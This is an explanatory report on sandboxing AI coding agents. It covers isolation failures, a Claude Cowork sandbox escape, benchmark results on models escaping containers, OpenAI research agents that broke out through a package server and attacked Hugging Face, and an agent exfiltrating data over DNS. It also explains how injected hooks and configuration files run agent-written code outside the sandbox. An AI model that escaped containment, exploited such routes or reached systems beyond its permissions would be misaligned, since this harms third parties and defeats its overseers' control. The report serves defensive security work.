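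The study recorded both pinned versions in May 2026, and either project may have updated since, so an operator should check the engine version in the current release. Customers of e2b's hosted service cannot check because the company does not publish the version it runs.

Daytona had the weakest isolation of the five but was up to date, because its standard installation used the copy of runc that comes with Docker, which included all the fixes. Ubuntu 24.04's own runc package lacked the November fixes, which Ubuntu considered too intrusive to add to an older version. gVisor's users were even better off, because Google released the fixes for four recent flaws between 165 and 458 days before the corresponding CVEs appeared.

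### "No published CVEs, so safe"

Libkrun, the engine behind microsandbox, had no published vulnerabilities. This doesn't show that it is the safest of the five, because a CVE appears only when someone finds and reports a flaw. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no academic study of libkrun's security and no public fuzzing of it (feeding a program many unusual inputs to see what breaks). They treat its risk as unmeasured and leave it out of their ranking by CVE count.

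The study's original plan stated that Firecracker had no published escape from the virtual machine. That statement became outdated in early 2026, and it may never have been quite accurate, because the same study lists an older memory flaw as a potential escape. The PCI flaw was present in every version from 1.13.0 until the fix, including the months before anyone reported it.

The absence of reported escapes is stronger evidence of security when people have searched hard for flaws. Google fuzzes gVisor continuously and publishes the results, and the two-year record contains three CVEs but no escapes. That is better evidence than libkrun's empty record, although Google may also have fixed some flaws without requesting a CVE. Fuzzing programs help only if they are run. Cloud Hypervisor had 18 of them, including one for the disk code that contained the memory flaw, but its automated checks compiled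 them without running them. An outside auditor found the flaw by hand.

### "Virtual machine, so safe"

*The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a public scheme that scores sandboxes from 0 to 4 on each of seven layers. Kernel-enforced limits such as Landlock and seccomp get a 3 for strength, while a microVM gets a 4 because the protected resource does not exist inside it. Nearly all the product scores come from documentation rather than tests, according to the article.

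The higher score is reasonable as a statement about design. If two products are equally well maintained, code in the one with a separate kernel has to break through more to reach the host. But because the scheme scores the type of sandbox, arrakis would earn the same 4 as any other microVM, despite an engine with two known flaws and an open /dev/kvm.

A virtual machine also protects only what stays outside it. Prasakis's own microVM sandbox is meant to protect the running host system and the files that the user has not mounted, and to keep the agent from sending out data held in the sandbox or attacking other machines. If the developer mounts her project folder so that the agent can repair the date parser, code in the guest can change or delete everything in that folder without exploiting a vulnerability. If she mounts a folder that contains her login keys, code in the guest can read them,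 and only the rules for outgoing traffic can stop it from sending them out.

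## How code gets out of an agent's sandbox

Code can get out of a sandbox without breaking it. The operator may have chosen settings that give the code control of the host, or a program outside the sandbox may run a file that the agent wrote inside it. Sorting escapes by what failed helps because each kind of failure needs a different repair.

| What failed | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The settings | The operator starts a container in privileged mode | Change the settings |
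| The kernel or the sandbox software | Code exploits a flaw in Linux or in runc | Install the fix, or put a second kernel in between |
| A resource shared with the host | The sandbox can reach more of the host's disk than the task needs | Share less, or share it read-only |
| A trusted program outside | An editor runs a settings file that the agent wrote | Stop the agent from writing the file, or sandbox the editor too |

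Some escapes need two of these failures. In Anthropic's Claude Cowork, code had to exploit a kernel flaw inside a virtual machine before it reached the host through a shared disk.

### Settings that give code control of the host

Suppose the developer's tests start a database in its own container. To let them do this inside the agent's sandbox, she gives the sandbox access to the Docker socket, the local connection through which programs send commands to Docker's background service. That service has administrator rights, so code in the sandbox can now tell it to start another container with the host's whole disk mounted, and use that container to read or change any file on the host. Docker is working as designed, so there is no bug to patch.

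Linux capabilities can cause similar problems. They divide the administrator's powers into separate rights, so an operator can grant a container one without the rest. Some capabilities are enough for an escape on their own, such as the one that lets a program load code into the kernel and the one that lets it read files regardless of their permissions.

Agents can find such openings by themselves. In a hacking exercise that OpenAI documented in 2024, its o1 model scanned the network, found a misconfigured Docker interface on the machine that hosted the test, and used it to start containers and read protected files (cited in Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, 2026).

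### Kernel flaws and shared resources

Several well-known Linux flaws that can let code out of a container involve files that programs share in memory. The kernel keeps a single copy of a file for all the programs that read it, and is supposed to make a private copy before a program changes anything, which is called copy-on-write. Dirty COW, disclosed in 2016, let a program with the right timing change the shared copy, even if it only had permission to read the file. Dirty Pipe, disclosed in 2022, had a similar effect by a different mechanism. If the host later runs the altered file with administrator rights, the attacker's code runs on the host.

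In a virtual machine, a flaw in the guest's kernel exposes only the guest, but a shared folder can still give the attacker a way to the host if it contains more than the task requires. Sharing too much is also dangerous in a container. For example, if a container can write to the folder that holds the host's system settings, code can escape without exploiting a kernel flaw by adding a scheduled task there, which the host will run.

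Bad settings and excessive sharing overlap, because someone has to configure what is shared. Distinguishing them still helps in finding the problem, since a check of the container's privileges will not reveal that a harmless-looking shared folder contains the developer's login keys.

### Files that a trusted program runs later

A coding agent has to write files in the project folder, and some of the files there contain instructions for other programs. A hook, for instance, is a command that an agent program runs automatically at a certain event, such as when the user submits a prompt. Editor settings and the client's list of MCP servers can also contain commands.

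Suppose an attacker uses a bug report to trick the agent into adding a hook to the project's settings. The sandbox allows this because the settings file is in a folder the agent may change. The next time the developer submits a prompt, the agent program runs the hook outside the sandbox, with the developer's full privileges. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, warns that hooks and the commands that start MCP servers often run outside the sandbox, and that a malicious hook in a shared repository can affect everyone who clones the repository.

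It is debatable whether this counts as a sandbox escape. The kernel enforced every rule it had, and no code crossed a boundary while it was running. A vendor could reasonably reply that the sandbox worked and the user's own editor ran the command. Defining an escape as running anything the agent wrote would also be too broad. It would cover every successful coding session, including this one once the developer runs the repaired date parser she asked for on her laptop.

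A useful test for an escape is whether a person decided to run the file. A developer who starts the repaired program knows that she is running the agent's code and can read it first. She makes no such decision when she opens a folder or submits a prompt, and the sandbox was there to prevent commands from running without one. An automatic hook therefore counts as an escape. The definition used here depends on the effect outside the sandbox and does not require a broken boundary. The Windsurf flaw described earlier also fits, because Windsurf ran a new command as soon as the agent changed its own list of tool servers.

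### NVIDIA's recommended controls

NVIDIA divides its advice into controls that it considers mandatory and others that it recommends.

| Control | Status |
|---|---|
| Block network traffic except to known destinations | Mandatory |
| Block writing to files outside the project folder | Mandatory |
| Block writing to configuration files, wherever they are | Mandatory |
| Block reading files outside the project folder | Recommended |
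| Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts, including hooks and tool servers | Recommended |
| Use a virtual machine, so that the sandbox has its own kernel | Recommended |
| Ask the user each time an action would break the isolation rules | Recommended |
| Keep passwords and keys away from the agent | Recommended |
| Clear out or rebuild the sandbox, so that code and secrets do not accumulate | Recommended |

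The second mandatory control covers files such as the shell's startup file, which runs whenever the developer opens a terminal. An agent that can write to this file doesn't need a hook to get code running outside the sandbox. Other personal settings files contain web addresses, and an attacker who changes one of these addresses can redirect private data to another machine.

NVIDIA's third control would prevent the agent from changing its own configuration even with the user's approval, so that only a person editing the file by hand could change it. Approval fatigue makes the user's permission a weak safeguard here. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure does not prove that users were careless, but a malicious request would arrive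 among many that deserved approval.

NVIDIA says the operating system should enforce these rules because the agent program cannot do it reliably. The program can inspect a command before starting it but cannot control what that command then starts, so an attacker can use a permitted command to run a forbidden one. Seatbelt, the macOS mechanism described earlier, applies the same limits to every process in the sandbox, however it started.

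Developers do ask agents to set up hooks and editor settings, and if agents are blocked from writing to configuration files, developers have to copy those changes in by hand. Blocking also works only for files that someone has listed, while new editors and build tools keep adding file types that can contain commands. Sandboxing the editor and everything it starts is more thorough, because a hook the agent writes would then run under the agent's own restrictions. It is also much harder to impose on developers, which may be why NVIDIA only recommends it. NVIDIA bases its list of controls on its team's experience of attacks and gives no measurements of how many attacks each control stops.

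### A virtual machine with the whole Mac inside it

Claude Cowork is an Anthropic product that works with files on a user's computer. According to Anthropic, the desktop version runs shell commands and code written by the model in a Linux virtual machine. Web fetches, local tool servers and the agent loop run directly on the computer under the application's own permission rules. The user connects the folders that Cowork may use. An Anthropic employee who signs as Felix wrote that the virtual machine gives "hard guarantees at the boundary", which he did not find in other kinds of sandbox.

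On 23 July 2026, the security company Accomplish AI disclosed a sandbox escape it named SharedRoot. Its researchers connected one folder to a new session and sent a short message. According to The Hacker News, the agent then read and wrote files across the Mac without requesting permission. Those files could include login keys and cloud credentials.

Cowork's session ran in a virtual machine under a temporary, unprivileged account that could access only the connected folders. But Cowork had also mounted the Mac's entire file system in the virtual machine with write permission, and only the virtual machine's root account could access that mount. Protecting the Mac's other files therefore depended on keeping the session's code from becoming root.

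The guest's kernel had a flaw, CVE-2026-46331, in the code that edits network packets. Normally only an administrator can use that code, but Linux can let an ordinary user create a private network and hold administrator rights within it, which were enough to reach the flaw. SOCRadar's *SharedRoot* (2026) explains that the kernel chose which memory to copy before calculating how much a change would cover. A write could then alter a shared copy of a file, much as in Dirty COW. A privileged helper program in the virtual machine ran the altered data, which gave the session root access to the guest and therefore to the mount.

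The hypervisor, which separates the virtual machine from the Mac, did not fail, but a single kernel flaw still exposed all the Mac's files, as it would have in a container. The attack did not give administrator rights on the Mac, because Cowork's application runs as the logged-in user. That limit offers little protection on a personal machine, where the user's account owns nearly everything worth stealing. An attacker who can write to the user's shell startup file can also run commands the next time the user opens a terminal.

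Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork*, an independent examination of the product, had noted that the product's main service ran as root inside the virtual machine with several standard protections turned off. Pluto Security concluded that the security boundary was the virtual machine, not the separation between processes within it. That design is defensible when root access inside the virtual machine gives an attacker nothing outside it, but because the whole disk was mounted, the separation between processes was the only protection left.

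### Did Anthropic fix it?

News reports disagree about whether Anthropic fixed the Claude Cowork flaw. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that about 500,000 users were exposed "before the issue was addressed". OECD's *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, also says Anthropic addressed the problem, but an AI system wrote the summary. The Hacker News contradicts itself, referring to users affected "prior to it being patched" but also reporting that Anthropic closed the vulnerability report "without issuing a fix".

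Anthropic classed the researchers' submission about Claude Cowork as informative because the vulnerability was in Linux and adopting the existing Linux fix would resolve it, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropicの「Claude Cowork」、サンドボックスを突破しMacの機密情報にアクセス可能* (2026). SOCRadar reported that Anthropic regarded the researchers' further suggestions as defence in depth. The latest version of Cowork ran sessions in the cloud by default, where the route to the user's disk did not appear to exist, but The Hacker News reported that people who ran the agent locally were still exposed.

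As of late July 2026, most new sessions were probably safe because they no longer ran on the Mac, but there was no reported change to the mount itself. The 500,000 figure is Accomplish AI's estimate of local users, not a count of victims. SOCRadar found no confirmed attacks, and the researchers did not identify which versions of the application were affected.

*A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a later post by Rieseberg, who works at Anthropic, that describes the sharing differently. The post describes the old local version as "mapping in just the data you explicitly added to your session". This is true of what the session's ordinary account could see. If Accomplish AI is right, the virtual machine as a whole had access to more data, and the attack exploited that difference.

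Rieseberg gives other reasons for the move to the cloud. Users disliked the local virtual machine's effect on disk space, battery power and speed, and their work stopped when they closed the laptop. The new design does have a security advantage, because the desktop application handles the virtual machine's requests for files on the user's computer. Even code running as root in the virtual machine should then get only the files that the application sends. This depends on the application checking each path properly, a check that Anthropic's Git server once lacked.

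Anthropic is right that the exploited bug was in Linux, and installing the kernel fix would have stopped this attack. But a virtual machine is supposed to contain the damage when the guest's kernel has a flaw. Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI argues that similar flaws regularly appear in the same part of Linux, so a product that relies on patching it is "structurally one bug behind". His argument is stronger here because Anthropic could have removed the danger permanently by mounting only the connected folders.

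Accomplish AI's other suggestions would each block a step of the attack. They include forbidding ordinary users from creating their own namespaces in the guest, tightening the system-call filter and stopping Linux from loading unused kernel modules automatically. Anyone who still runs local sessions should check the guest's kernel version as well as the application's. SOCRadar warns that security software on the Mac cannot inspect activity inside the virtual machine. Unexpected changes to files outside the connected folders may be the first visible sign of an attack.

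### Attacks that start on the user's computer

Two other reports about Cowork involve an attacker who can already run code on the user's computer. Rapid7 lists CVE-2026-7574, a flaw in how some Mac versions started the virtual machine. Before starting it, Cowork checked that the disk image existed and contained a version marker, but didn't check whether anyone had changed the image's contents. A program running under the user's account could put its own code in the image, and that code would run in the virtual machine at every later start, with access to the mounted folders.

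The security company Armadin found that a local attacker on Windows could make Claude Cowork run commands as root in its sandbox and turn off the sandbox's network restrictions. According to SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026), Anthropic does not consider this a security issue because the attacker must already be running code on the host.

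That answer is reasonable if the sandbox exists to protect the computer from the agent. An attacker who controls the user's account can read her files without Cowork, and code that starts on the host has not escaped the sandbox. But the attacker does gain a place to work that ordinary security software can barely monitor. A company that monitors its laptops may care about that, even if Anthropic's threat model excludes it.

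### How SandboxEscapeBench tests agents

These cases show that escapes are possible, but not how often an agent would manage one. SandboxEscapeBench, the benchmark that Marchand and colleagues built with the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures this for containers.

Each test puts an agent in a container inside a virtual machine. The virtual machine serves as the "host" and holds a file with a secret string. The agent succeeds if it submits that exact string, which it should be able to get only by leaving the container. An agent that gets out is still inside the virtual machine and cannot reach the machine that runs the experiment.

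The benchmark has 18 tasks, each with a known weakness. Four concern orchestration software, which manages many containers (here Kubernetes and related programs), eight the container runtime and its settings, and six the kernel. Security experts rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Estimated time for an expert | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Under 10 minutes | Privileged mode, exposed Docker socket, writable host settings |
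| 2 | 3 | About 10 to 30 minutes | Excessive rights in Kubernetes, process list shared with the host |
| 3 | 7 | About 30 minutes to 2 hours | Older runc flaws, Dirty COW, Dirty Pipe |
| 4 | 2 | About 30 minutes to 1 hour | Two Kubernetes flaws |
| 5 | 3 | 1 to 2 hours | Two Linux kernel flaws and one in the runtime CRI-O |

The agent could run shell commands and had root privileges in most of the containers. It was told that it was in a container and had to get out, but not which weakness the container had. Marchand and colleagues ran each model five times on each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per run.

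### The first results

GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18% of its runs and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, in 16%. Both leading models succeeded in 40% of their runs at difficulty 3, and neither succeeded in any at difficulty 4 or 5.

Opus 4.5 escaped in 49% of runs overall, but its success depended heavily on the difficulty of the task. If it completed all 90 planned runs, 49% corresponds to 44 successes. Fourteen of these were at difficulty 3, which leaves 30, the same as the number of runs on the six easiest tasks. Opus 4.5 would therefore have escaped every time from containers with the simplest mistakes, such as an exposed Docker socket. The lack of success on the hardest tasks is weaker evidence, because it comes from only five tasks and 25 runs per model.

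An update added to the paper after publication puts Opus 4.5's success rate at 56%, or about 50 of 90 runs, which is six more successes than in the original breakdown by difficulty. The difference remains unexplained. A larger token budget doesn't seem to account for it, because the paper lists the original models as having run with 2.5 million tokens and only the newer ones with more.

The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget was multiplied by a given factor. Many runs cost around one dollar, so a modest success rate is poor protection if an agent can keep trying. At 20% per attempt, five independent attempts would succeed at least once about two-thirds of the time.

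Marchand and colleagues also told some agents which weakness to look for. In runs of fewer than 100,000 tokens, this hint helped both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 considerably, so finding the weakness seems to have been a large part of the difficulty in short runs. With more tokens, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5.

GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27% of its runs, although it was newer than GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its abilities as an agent, but at least part of the low score probably reflects unwillingness to continue rather than a lack of skill. In their analysis of the transcripts, GPT-5.2 stopped working before its tokens ran out in 92.3% of its failures, and about 46% of its runs contained language typical of a refusal.

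### Claude Mythos Preview and the longer runs

Marchand and colleagues later tested newer models with up to 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the original limit. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, solved each of the 18 tasks at least once in five runs. They concluded that the public benchmark was saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish the strongest models from one another.

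The paper contrasts this 100% with the 56% for Opus 4.5, but the 100% is the share of tasks solved at least once, while the 56% is the share of runs that succeeded. Mythos Preview failed in 14 runs. If it made the same 90 runs, it succeeded in about 84% of them, which is the fairer figure to compare with 56%. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each succeeded in about two-thirds of their runs. The rise is still large, though the larger token budget accounts for some of it.

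In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, the model tried an exploit that crashed the container or the whole virtual machine, so it could not issue further commands. Crashes also occurred in 20 of Opus 4.6's 31 failures and 15 of GPT-5.5's 32. Marchand and colleagues count crashes as failures because a crash would end the agent's access in a real deployment and probably attract attention. This scoring rule is fair, but it assumes that someone is monitoring the agent. If a system automatically restarts crashed containers and lets the agent resume, the agent loses only one attempt.

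### Unplanned ways out

While building the benchmark, the team discovered that models had escaped by four unintended routes. Two used default login details that the virtual machine software had left in place. The other two exploited a different kernel flaw from the one the task was meant to test. In one of these, Opus 4.5 identified the kernel's version, determined that it was vulnerable to Dirty COW, and used that flaw instead of the planned route.

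The team closed these routes and then checked successful runs for other ways out. They had left default logins in the environment even though they designed it to test containment. A developer who builds a sandbox in an afternoon will probably leave more openings than they did.

### What the benchmark leaves out

SandboxEscapeBench measures whether an agent can exploit a weakness that the team put in each container. A success rate of 84% is therefore not the chance of escaping from a properly configured and updated container. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, which covers the first results, notes that every successful escape used an already disclosed flaw. AISI also keeps a private set of tests.

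The agent had been told to escape, in instructions that presented the work as authorised security research, so the benchmark gives little information about how often an agent would try to escape during ordinary work. Agents have escaped without being told to, most prominently in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The benchmark also had no defender watching the containers, so the agent did not need to avoid detection.

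The test may have been harder than a real attack, because the agents had no web search, long-term memory or other aids that could improve their performance. It also did not cover attacks on the virtual machine monitor, so the results do not measure how well a microVM would contain an agent.

Marchand and colleagues recommend assuming by default that plain Docker isolation is insufficient. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises using at least a virtual machine, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges. This setup would help against the kernel flaws in the benchmark. Operators can fix the easiest and most reliably exploited weaknesses by changing a setting.

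*SandboxBench*, a separate benchmark in Inspect Evals, uses a container with no planted weakness. Eight of its 15 challenges involve escaping from a container, three involve sending data out, and four involve finding passwords or keys. To pass an escape challenge, the agent has to write a particular file on the host. Reading the host's files or pointing out a weakness is not enough.

Gemini 2.5 Pro escaped in five of the eight challenges. One of its three failures was in the container with Docker's default settings. This result is the most relevant to developers who have avoided the obvious mistakes, but several generations of stronger models have since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro. In another failure, the container lacked files that the agent needed to build a kernel module, which had little to do with the sandbox.

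GPT-4o-mini, a small and much older model, passed the same five challenges as GPT-5. The prompts in these runs included hints about which techniques and file locations to use, and Inspect Evals had not yet published results without hints. Even a weak model can escape a container when the operator has effectively given that container control of the host and the model knows where to look.

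## Network access and credentials inside a sandbox

A microVM with no shared folders can still leak everything inside it over a network connection. Suppose the date parser needs a newer version of a library, and the developer turns on network access so the agent can download it. Depending on how she does this, the code inside the sandbox may gain any of three things, and stronger isolation from the host would not remove any of them.

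| What the code has | Example | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| A destination it can contact | A public package registry | A place to send data |
| A service that acts for it | A company server that downloads packages on request | Whatever that service can reach or do |
| A credential it can use | A token for the private bug tracker | The token's permissions |

A firewall rule limits which destinations a sandbox can reach, but not what a permitted service does for the sandbox or what a credential allows, so the last two each need their own control.

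### Allowlists and the reach they lend

Network traffic leaving a sandbox (egress) often goes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections for the code inside. The proxy has an allowlist of permitted hosts. When the agent's package installer requests a library, the proxy checks the host name against the list and either makes the connection or refuses it. Because the list is kept outside the sandbox, even code that controls everything inside cannot edit it.

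With HTTPS, the proxy can normally read the host name and port but not the content. It can decrypt the content only if programs in the sandbox trust a certificate that the proxy controls. Without decryption, downloading a library from a code-hosting site looks much the same as uploading the developer's source code to an attacker's account on that site. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox built on Firecracker and acknowledges that it has this limit. The system controls which hosts an agent may contact but does not check what the agent sends them.

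A permitted host can also pass requests on to hosts outside the allowlist. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) warns that if sandboxed code can take over an allowed service, it can reach everything that service can reach. For example, if the sandbox can contact a package server that has full internet access, one flaw in that server may give the sandbox the same access.

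Some services on an allowlist can connect a sandbox to other sites even though the services themselves have no vulnerability. Ghosh gives the example of the Go programming language's module proxy, which fetches from other sites at its caller's request and could therefore relay data out of the sandbox. Operators have to check what each service on the allowlist can itself contact.

### The package server at OpenAI

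In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access and turned off some of its usual safeguards. The agents still had to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to JFrog's Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran on its own systems. Artifactory fetched packages from public registries for the agents, and many sandboxes shared one credential for it.

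The arrangement meant that sandboxes didn't have to contact public registries directly, and it made package installation more reliable. But it also combined a network destination, a service and a credential in one program. In a timeline that Willison quotes, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, later described the package server as one of the agents' main permitted routes to the internet.

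Artifactory lacked two checks.

| Missing check | What its absence allowed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Does this address belong to a source the server should use? | A user could make Artifactory contact other destinations, a case of server-side request forgery (SSRF) | Refuse every other destination |
| Is the signature on this token valid? | A user with ordinary access could obtain an administrator's token | Verify the signature before renewing the token |

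The signature matters because a token can contain its holder's rights. On 27 July, JFrog published four advisories for SSRF flaws and one, CVE-2026-65616, for the token signature problem. The advisories do not identify which SSRF flaw OpenAI's agents used.

GitLab and OpenAI give different accounts of how the two flaws fit together. GitLab's account of 12 August presents both as parts of one escape that took about an hour. OpenAI's full technical report, published two weeks later with the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), dates the token flaw to 26 June. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI rebuilt the server, removed the shared credential from new sandboxes and blocked the vulnerable token routes. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and early on 8 July the agents reached the public internet through a separate flaw in the same product.

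Blocking the token routes removed one danger, but the rebuilt server could still contact the internet on a sandbox's behalf. On 9 July, an agent that had gained root access to the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, but the agent then reached the internet through Artifactory. The first outside connection came a day before the earliest record of root access to that virtual machine, so a stronger virtual machine alone would probably not have kept the agents offline.

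The severity ratings gave little warning of this. JFrog rates all four SSRF flaws from July as Medium. That may be fair for a typical installation, but OpenAI's package server was part of the sandbox's boundary, which a general severity rating cannot reflect. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65616* (2026) rates the token flaw 8.8 but lists exploitation as "none", a month after OpenAI's agents had exploited it. A "none" entry in other vulnerability records is therefore weak evidence that nobody has exploited a flaw.

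### What the agents reached, and what changed

Once online, the agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems and used credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of the production programs that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator access to one cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before either company had linked the attack to OpenAI. It reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and it verified that its published software was clean. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

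Weaknesses in both OpenAI's network design and Hugging Face's processing system contributed to the breach. Hugging Face's system could be made to run code from a malicious dataset, and any capable attacker on the internet might have exploited this. Hugging Face closed the code paths that allowed it, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. OpenAI had intended its agents to have no route to Hugging Face, but the package server gave them one.

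On 20 July, OpenAI required microVMs for this research environment and at first denied all outbound traffic. It also blocked access to Artifactory and later removed it entirely. Under the new design, high-risk sandboxes are not allowed any direct or indirect internet access, except to a cached service for specific tasks. Separate layers at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster enforce these limits, and further controls are meant to stop a compromised service from opening new routes for itself. This account comes from OpenAI, and some of the work was still under way when it was published.

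JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) instead calls the speed of repair the leading factor in security and says OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's timeline, in which agents first used Artifactory to reach outside hosts on 26 May and were still exploiting flaws in it in July. A vendor also cannot repair a flaw before someone reports it. Until then, only the surrounding network can limit the damage.

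Later advisories strengthen the case for limiting what the server can reach. JFrog disclosed two more SSRF flaws in Artifactory on 25 August. Three days later it patched CVE-2026-82329, which could give administrator access to an attacker with no credentials, and The Stack reports public exploitation from 1 September. An operator who relied on patching alone would have had to patch ahead of attackers several times in one summer. JFrog advises customers to assume that agents will find and use any resource they can access. That assumption is a better basis for designing the network than JFrog's argument about speed.

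### Name lookups as an outbound path

An allowlist for web traffic may leave other traffic unchecked, including the DNS lookups that programs make before they connect to a host. The sandbox sends each lookup to a nearby DNS resolver. If the resolver does not have the answer, it passes the lookup on until the lookup reaches a name server that the domain's owner controls.

The owner of a domain's name server receives the names looked up under that domain and chooses the answers. Each lookup can therefore carry a little data out of the sandbox and a little back in, even if the sandbox never connects directly to that server. DNS rebinding is a different attack, which uses the address in the answer to redirect later traffic.

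Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in microVMs, applied its allowlist only to HTTP and HTTPS, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026). Whenever the sandbox's network had an internet connection, the built-in DNS server forwarded any name to the host's resolver without checking the policy. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) lists versions from 0.13.0 up to, but not including, 0.33.0 as affected. A developer who tested the allowlist with a web browser would have seen it block forbidden sites and might reasonably have concluded that it worked.

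Docker disclosed a similar gap on the same day, 18 June 2026. Its product blocked ICMP, the protocol behind the "ping" command, when it created a sandbox's network. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026), the product did not reapply the block when Docker's background service restarted and rebuilt the network from disk. Operators therefore need to test the rules after a restart, using other kinds of traffic as well as web requests.

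According to Ghosh, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that a research agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot by sending data through DNS, which the company's network filter did not cover. OpenAI had published its plan for tighter network controls only weeks earlier.

One remedy is a resolver that answers only for names on the allowlist. Ghosh's system goes further and gives the virtual machine no network card. The code inside sends the hostname over a private channel to the proxy, which looks up the address. If the host is not on the allowlist, the proxy waits for approval before looking up the name, because the lookup itself could carry data out.

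The proxy then pins the address to prevent DNS rebinding. It also refuses connections to private addresses and the cloud metadata service, even if the allowlist permits them. Software that makes its own DNS queries or uses protocols other than TCP will not work in such a sandbox unless someone adapts it.

### Keeping secrets outside the sandbox

The developer's agent may need a token to open a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes into the project. If the token is inside the sandbox, any code running there may be able to read it, including a package the agent has just installed. Docker describes a campaign in which a poisoned JavaScript package searched computers for files containing passwords, login keys and access tokens.

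Credential injection lets the agent use the token without holding it. The sandbox contains only a placeholder, which is useless as a credential. The agent's software puts the placeholder into its request where the token would normally go. The proxy outside the sandbox checks the destination, replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request on. The service receives an ordinary authenticated request, so it needs no changes.

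The proxy has to decrypt the request to make this replacement. In Ghosh's system, the proxy adds the secret only to one chosen header, and only in requests to the exact hosts assigned to that secret. It blocks the request if the placeholder or the real value appears anywhere else in traffic it can read. It also removes the real value from replies, because a service might repeat part of the request.

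Credential injection makes a token harder to steal but does not prevent its misuse, so the token still needs narrow permissions. If the developer's token can delete a repository, code in the sandbox can send a deletion request through the proxy without having access to the token. The code loses this ability when the sandbox stops, whereas a stolen token keeps working until it expires or someone revokes it.

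A service may also issue new tokens in exchange for the injected token. A proxy that removes only the injected token from replies would pass the new ones into the sandbox, where code could read them. This is another reason to block routes that issue or renew tokens.

### A secret sent to the wrong destination

CVE-2026-136998 affected Docker Sandboxes even though the product used credential injection. According to the technology outlet PCQuest, a proxy on the host handled authentication, and the microVM never contained the real credentials. Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found that the product did not properly restrict credentials to the destinations a developer had authorised. A changed third-party kit, which supplies configuration for an agent, could redirect a credential to an unauthorised destination without new approval from the developer.

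The proxy was a confused deputy that had the developer's key and used it for whoever had changed the kit, so no code had to escape from the virtual machine or read a secret inside it. As with tool servers, the developer's approval of the kit did not cover later changes.

A safe design therefore has to control both where a secret is stored and who can change where it is sent. The developer should approve each secret's destination, and the software should store that approved destination where neither the sandbox nor the kit can alter it. A general allowlist would help only if the kit could not change it either.

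Thirteen integrations, including those for OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub, shared the same credential code, so one missing check exposed them all and could be repaired in one place. An attacker could run up a large bill with an AI company's key, or might gain access to private source code with a GitHub token. The demonstration used a test Anthropic credential, and PCQuest reports no confirmation of widespread exploitation.

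Docker's fix, released in version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026, enforces the approved destinations for API keys and OAuth credentials. Upgrading does not protect keys that have already leaked, so PCQuest advises developers to replace any that may have. The affected versions begin at 0.43.0, ten minor releases after the DNS repair, so a developer who updated regularly would have received the DNS fix and later installed the credential flaw.

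A change to a kit should require approval only when it would send a secret to a new destination. Docker could have asked for approval after every change, but that would invite approval fatigue. Requests under the narrower rule should be rare, and each would ask something specific enough for a developer to answer, such as whether the kit may send their GitHub token to a given address.

### What the controls cost

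Every control on egress prevents some legitimate work, though the costs vary widely.

| Control | What it limits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| No network access | All traffic from the sandbox | The agent cannot download a missing library or read online documentation |
| A package server that can contact only listed registries | What an attacker can reach through the server | Packages from a new source fail until someone adds it |
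| Blocked administrative and token routes | Changes to the server and new credentials | Almost nothing for an agent that only downloads, but publishing or administration needs another path |
| Name lookups outside the sandbox | Data leaving through DNS | Some programs fail or need adapting |
| Credentials tied to exact destinations | Where a secret can go | Someone has to maintain the list, and the proxy has to decrypt traffic |
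| Human approval for new hosts | Connections nobody foresaw | The agent has to wait, and the user may approve too readily |

Blocking a package server's administrative routes usually gives the most protection for the effort. GitLab points out that a client which only downloads packages has no reason to use the server's administrative, configuration or token-renewal routes. An operator can block them once and lose very little functionality. GitLab also recommends monitoring the package server, whose normal traffic is uniform enough for a long connection or a bulk upload to stand out.

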